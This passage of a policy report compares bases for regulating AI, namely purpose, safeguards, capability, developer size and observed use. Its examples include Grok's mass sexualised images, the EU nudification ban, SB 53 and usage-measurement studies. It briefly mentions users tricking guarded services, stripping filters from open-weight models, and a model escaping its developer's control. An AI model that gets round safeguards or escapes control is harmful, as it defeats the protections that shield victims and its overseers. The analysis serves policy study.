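The seller of a general assistant loses far less by disclaiming a use than the maker of narrow software does. The seller can disclaim recruitment, or diagnosis, as the sellers of the health chatbots do, and still attract recruiters and patients through the assistant's reputation.

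Employers don't need advanced AI to get around a rule with a nominal human decision. New York's law also covers statistical models, and an employer could try to avoid it by adding a recruiter's signature to a simple points system. Any rule that exempts systems when a person makes the final decision gives companies a reason to claim that a person does. Under the Commission's stricter draft on hiring, a recruiter's review doesn't by itself take a ranking system out of the high-risk class.

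Release labels are even older. Software companies have called widely used products "beta" for years to lower customers' expectations. The label "not frontier" is more specific to AI, because models improve so quickly that a powerful one can stop counting as frontier within months. SB 53 addresses much of this problem by setting a fixed computation threshold, though that threshold has the same weaknesses as those in the AI Act.

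Uncertainty about which category a system belongs to is the problem most closely tied to general capability. Older search engines didn't also write essays or offer emotional support, so regulators had little trouble classifying them. With ChatGPT, regulators had to pick one function and leave the classification of the rest in doubt. A provider might similarly divide a hiring system into parts that each look harmless.

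The remedies that got results relied on facts that outsiders could see or that companies had to report. Anyone could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro was publicly available without a model card, and OpenAI had to publish its number of search users. Whether New York's law applies depends on how much weight an employer gives to a score, which only the employer knows, and two years of complaint-based enforcement didn't reveal it. The city could ask every employer that uses scoring software to publish its reason for thinking no audit is needed. Employers could still make false claims, but applicants and inspectors would have a specific statement to test.

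## Classifying by capability, safeguards or developer instead of use

Some lawmakers have begun to classify AI by something other than purpose, because a company that sells a general product can disclaim a sensitive use and lose little. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited certain image generators because they lack safeguards, even if nobody sells them for the forbidden use. California and New York base duties on how much computation went into a model and the size of the company that trained it. Some investors instead want a law that regulates only harmful uses, not models.

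### Grok and the limits of purpose

Grok is a general chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which owned the social network X at the time. In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok's account to alter photos of real women and children by removing their clothes or putting them in bikinis. Grok posted the results publicly.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok between 31 December and 8 January, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They examined 525,000 of the images with two AI models, one to find women and one to judge whether an image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

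The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research and campaign group, estimated that there were about three million sexualised images. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the group classed 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images as sexualised and applied that share to a total of 4.6 million. The group covered a slightly longer period and included images of men, children and anyone in underwear or swimwear, so the two estimates don't contradict each other.

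The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which the Center estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample contained so few, the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 by chance alone. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. That wording treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every sexualised image meets the legal definition.

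A ban based only on intended purpose would have been hard to apply to Grok, because xAI offered it as a general assistant and editing photographs is a lawful use. Other EU rules covered parts of the problem. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) points out that the Digital Services Act governs platforms such as X but not a separate app that digitally undresses people. The AI Act required labels on deepfakes, but labels don't stop people from making them.

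Vergnolle thinks better enforcement would have helped more than new law. X had to assess the risks of its service every year, but none of its three reports mentioned Grok. She argues that Grok was either part of X or a related system, so X was required to include it. That is a good argument about Grok, but it doesn't apply to a stand-alone app.

### What the ban prohibits

The European Parliament approved the ban by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as part of the 2026 amendments to the AI Act. It covers realistic images, video or audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent, and it covers child sexual abuse material. Under the text the European Union adopted, a provider may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

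- The provider intends the system to produce such material.
- The system's design or abilities make such material a foreseeable result that users can reproduce without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people report.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making the material. A magazine that illustrates travel articles with an image generator that has weak safeguards does not break the ban, although the generator's provider may be breaking it.

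Recital 12, which explains the ban, says providers may still develop the technical ability to make such images. That ability therefore counts against a system only if safeguards are missing. In the AI Act's chapter on the largest models, by contrast, a provider can't use safeguards to argue that its model poses no systemic risk.

The recital lists possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. That standard will rise as filters improve, so a product could become illegal without changing. It also doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. If users made 100,000 attempts and the safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, the system would still produce 100 images. Seck and Maier had warned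 about this vagueness in the earlier proposals and wanted providers to explain their safeguards in enough detail for independent technologists to test them.

The ban is also narrower than the scandal that prompted it. It doesn't cover partly nude pictures that hide intimate parts, so it would have missed many of Grok's bikini images, as Seck and Maier noted of the proposals. The 1.8 million images reflect what angered people, and nobody has published how many of them the ban would have stopped.

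### A nudifier, a guarded service and a downloadable model

An app that advertises its ability to undress people in photos is illegal because of its intended purpose. Telling users in the terms to obtain consent wouldn't make it legal, because the recital expects a system intended for intimate images of real people to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating their consent. Renaming the app a "swimwear preview" wouldn't help either, because the rule on foreseeable results would still apply if it produced the same pictures. This is a clear improvement on a category that a provider can leave by changing how it describes its product.

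A company can lawfully run a general image service on its own computers even if the model could make the forbidden pictures, because lawfulness depends on the whole system. The company has to block those pictures, watch for users who get round the blocks, and respond. On 8 January, X limited image-making through Grok's public account to paying users, and a week later it said the account would no longer produce images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's own app and website still let users make sexual images in private. Grok could therefore be judged lawful when used through one of these routes and unlawful through another.

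Someone who tricks a service with strong safeguards into generating a fake nude image of a colleague may fall outside the AI Act, because people acting privately don't count as deployers. Criminal law has to cover such cases. According to Seck and Maier, an EU directive will make it a crime in every member state from 2027 to produce such material and then make it accessible to the public.

A model with downloadable weights is the hardest of the three. If its only safeguard is a separate filter, a user may be able to remove it by deleting a few lines of code. That doesn't sound like a significant modification, though the regulation doesn't define "significant". If the developer trained the refusals into the model, or kept sexual images out of the training data, a user has to do more work, and the developer has a better defence. The ban covers systems, so a developer that publishes only the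 weights could also argue that it has released a model and not a system.

AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation that studies automated systems, supported a ban but worried about its effect on open-source developers. In *Addition to the AI Act*, its staff members Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued that nobody can guarantee a safeguard will hold. They wanted liability to fall on whoever removes the protection and builds a new system on the model, and they asked lawmakers to consider extra protection for developers who take reasonable precautions. The final text partly addresses this by requiring corrective measures only as far as they are reasonable for the system, given how the provider released it.

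The person who strips out the safeguards may be anonymous or outside Europe, while the original developer is easy to find. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) want the rules to explicitly cover the misuse of open-weight models, and to include "gateway" sites, which link to nudifier apps but make no images themselves. They found 22 members of the European Parliament on such sites, with an app linked beside their portraits or biographies. AlgorithmWatch's rule is fairer to a developer who took real precautions, but it leaves some victims with nobody to pursue.

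### The first days of the ban

Openly advertised nudifiers are the easiest systems to classify, and most of them stayed online. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reported that nine of the biggest sites were still available on 2 December. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) says the ten leading sites had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The one site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law.

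One day is too little time to judge enforcement. The ban carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and the European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta what they do to keep the apps off their services. But not all the authorities that must act against the sites are ready. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for enforcement.

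Outside testers can in principle check a product's safeguards by sending it requests and examining the responses, but companies can obstruct them. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into sexualized images. Tests involving child abuse material are also a crime unless national law gives the tester a defence, which the regulation recognises for legitimate safety evaluations.

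Lawmakers could copy this approach for other outputs that are harmful in themselves and can be recognised individually, such as working instructions for a nerve agent. It would work badly for hiring. A ranked list of applicants is legal if the ranking is fair, and no filter can determine that from a single list. Bias usually becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions.

### Regulating only harmful uses

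The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many AI companies, argues that governments should punish harmful uses of AI and not regulate model development. The laws it would rely on mainly apply after somebody has done something wrong, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules apply before a system is sold.

The best argument for regulating use is that laws against harmful uses already exist and don't depend on technology. Fraud is a crime whether a person or a chatbot wrote the letter, and employers may not discriminate, with or without software. A developer can't predict everything that customers will do with a general model, so a duty to guard against all of it would be expensive and partly guesswork. A company with six employees might give up because it couldn't afford the lawyers that Google could.

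Grok shows the problem with a rule aimed only at users. The authorities would have had to identify the people behind the requests and deal with each of them separately. Prosecuting the requests behind even one in a thousand of the 1.8 million images would have meant up to 1,800 cases. X reduced the number of new images within days by changing who could use the feature. When one company can prevent a harm with far less effort than the police would need to punish it, a law that doesn't cover the company is slow and wasteful.

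Defenders of the use-only position can answer that a use-based law may also punish someone who knowingly supplies a tool for crime, and that many feared harms from advanced models haven't happened. The first answer is sensible but gives up part of the principle, since it makes the supplier's conduct relevant again. The second is a fair reason to keep early duties light, but not to omit them, because a person who helps cause a mass poisoning can't undo it or compensate the victims. The use-only position is most convincing when courts can repair the harm and the culprit is easy to identify, such as when a landlord unlawfully rejects tenants.

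### Regulating capable models

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and gives the heaviest duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must explain how they assess "catastrophic risk", roughly the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Such an incident could involve help with making weapons, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law but shortens the 15-day deadline to 72 hours.

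The main argument for such laws is that they can apply before a model is used. A model that can plan an attack on a water system has that ability as soon as its training ends, before it has a customer or a stated purpose. Thieves might copy it that week. If the law applies only after a harmful use, the first chance to examine the model comes after the attack.

The federal government has gone further in practice, though not in statute. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework under which officials can examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. That month the Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as de facto licensing. The Information reported in November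 that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. If the criteria are secret, developers can't tell how to meet them, and the public can't tell whether officials apply them evenly.

Critics object that a model's capabilities are a poor guide to the harm it will cause, because nearly everyone who uses a model that can write an attack program will use it for something else. Computation is also an unreliable measure of capability, as the EU's experience with thresholds shows. Testing the model directly would be better, and can show that it can complete a dangerous task. But a model that fails the test may still have the ability, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or tools.

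Supporters can reply that SB 53's duties, mostly paperwork and reporting, are mild compared with the harms at stake and a reasonable burden for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. This reply would be weaker for a licensing system, in which a mistaken test result could keep a useful model off the market for months.

### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, policy analyst Dean Ball and law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan would place the main duties on the company. They suggest that a law might cover any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research and development each year, such as $1 billion. Financial regulators take a similar approach when they supervise a whole bank instead of approving each loan.

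Ball and Ramakrishnan's case rests partly on how quickly models change. A threshold for training computation can become outdated when developers find a way to make smaller models more capable, but a company that spends billions on AI this year will probably do so next year. Many of the risks also come from the company's conduct and aren't specific to one product. For example, weak security can let someone steal a model, and staff may give an unreleased model too much access to the company's own computers.

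Classifying by developer size can miss a small company with a dangerous system. Shultz and colleagues complain that the EU's strongest platform duties apply only to the largest services, while most sexual deepfakes are on small and often offshore sites. Those sites would fall far below a $1 billion threshold, and a start-up with a powerful protein-design model might too.

But size does matter when a harm depends on reach. Conger and colleagues compare Grok's output with Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos and still pictures aren't directly comparable, but a single feature on a large platform clearly exceeded the specialist sites' volume within days. Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents that Vergnolle cites. A developer-based rule could have required a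 larger team before anyone knew which feature would fail. Other laws would still have to cover the small sites.

A company might also try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Lawmakers can address this by counting affiliates together, as SB 53 does when it measures revenue.

### Measuring what people actually do

Companies that host their models can count uses instead of predicting them. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used automated classifiers to sort a sample of more than a million messages, so that no person had to read them. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. About 10% were requests for tutoring or teaching, 4.2% were about programming and 1.9% were about relationships or personal reflection.

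People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week by that July, so 1.9% comes to about 340 million. Whether ChatGPT counts as a companion would therefore depend on whether the test is the share of its messages that are for companionship, which is small, or the number, which few products made for companionship could match.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe Anthropic's method, Clio, in a 2024 paper of the same name. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Clio omits small groups from the results to protect the people in them. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic has also used Clio to find accounts that were working together to produce spam, even though their conversations looked harmless individually.

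These studies make a good case that a regulator could base duties on evidence of use. If 3% of an AI office assistant's business customers used it to rank job applicants, the provider could hardly call that use unforeseeable, even if its terms included a disclaimer.

The published figures can't support such a rule yet. The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts, but most hiring happens at work. Its main categories, such as writing and practical guidance, also don't match legal ones such as recruitment. A deeper problem is that random samples can miss rare uses. If users sought help with a weapon in one message in ten million, ChatGPT would have received about 1,800 such messages a week, and a random sample of a million would probably have contained none. Companies need to search for these messages specifically, which is more intrusive than counting topics.

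Privacy is the strongest objection. If a law made companies look for medical or romantic conversations and the data leaked, the leak would expose the people the law was meant to protect. Clio's summaries reduce that risk, and a regulator would need only totals. But the provider would still produce the totals itself, and nobody can produce them for models that people run on their own computers.

### The four tests applied to each basis

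The tests from the start of the report give different answers for each basis:

| Basis | Shows what a system can do? | Survives cheap changes? | Can an outsider check it? | Tracks harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful use only | No | Yes, since renaming a product doesn't change what a user did | Usually after a complaint or investigation | Yes, but after the event |
| Capability | Yes if tested, roughly if inferred from computation | Partly, since new tools can add abilities | Yes if the criteria and tests are public | For severe misuse, hardly at all for unfair decisions |
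| Safeguards | Shows what the product will do in practice | Yes on the provider's computers, often not after download | Yes, where testing is legal and the company allows it | Closely, for outputs that are harmful in themselves |
| Developer | No | Yes, if affiliates count together | Yes, from audited accounts | Loosely |
| Observed use | No | Yes | Only if the company shares its data | Well for common uses, badly for rare ones |

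A regulator could also add autonomy to any of these criteria, since a capable model that can run commands unsupervised needs closer attention than one that can only answer questions.

### A weak hiring program and an unreleased model

Suppose a small employer scores applicants with a program that deducts points for gaps in employment, and so rejects many mothers. The program does simple arithmetic, using far fewer than 10^26 operations. Its maker spends almost nothing on research, and no AI company has a record of its use. No rule based on advanced capability or developer size covers it. A hiring law or an ordinary discrimination law can, because those laws regulate what happens to applicants.

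Suppose a large developer finishes a model that can break into hospital networks and keeps it for its own research for three months. A regulator would have no product to classify by purpose and no customers whose use it could observe, so a law based only on use would not apply until someone used the model to attack a hospital. SB 53 would apply earlier, because it requires large developers to send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. If the developer had built the model with less computation than SB 53's threshold, only a rule aimed at the company itself would be sure to cover it.
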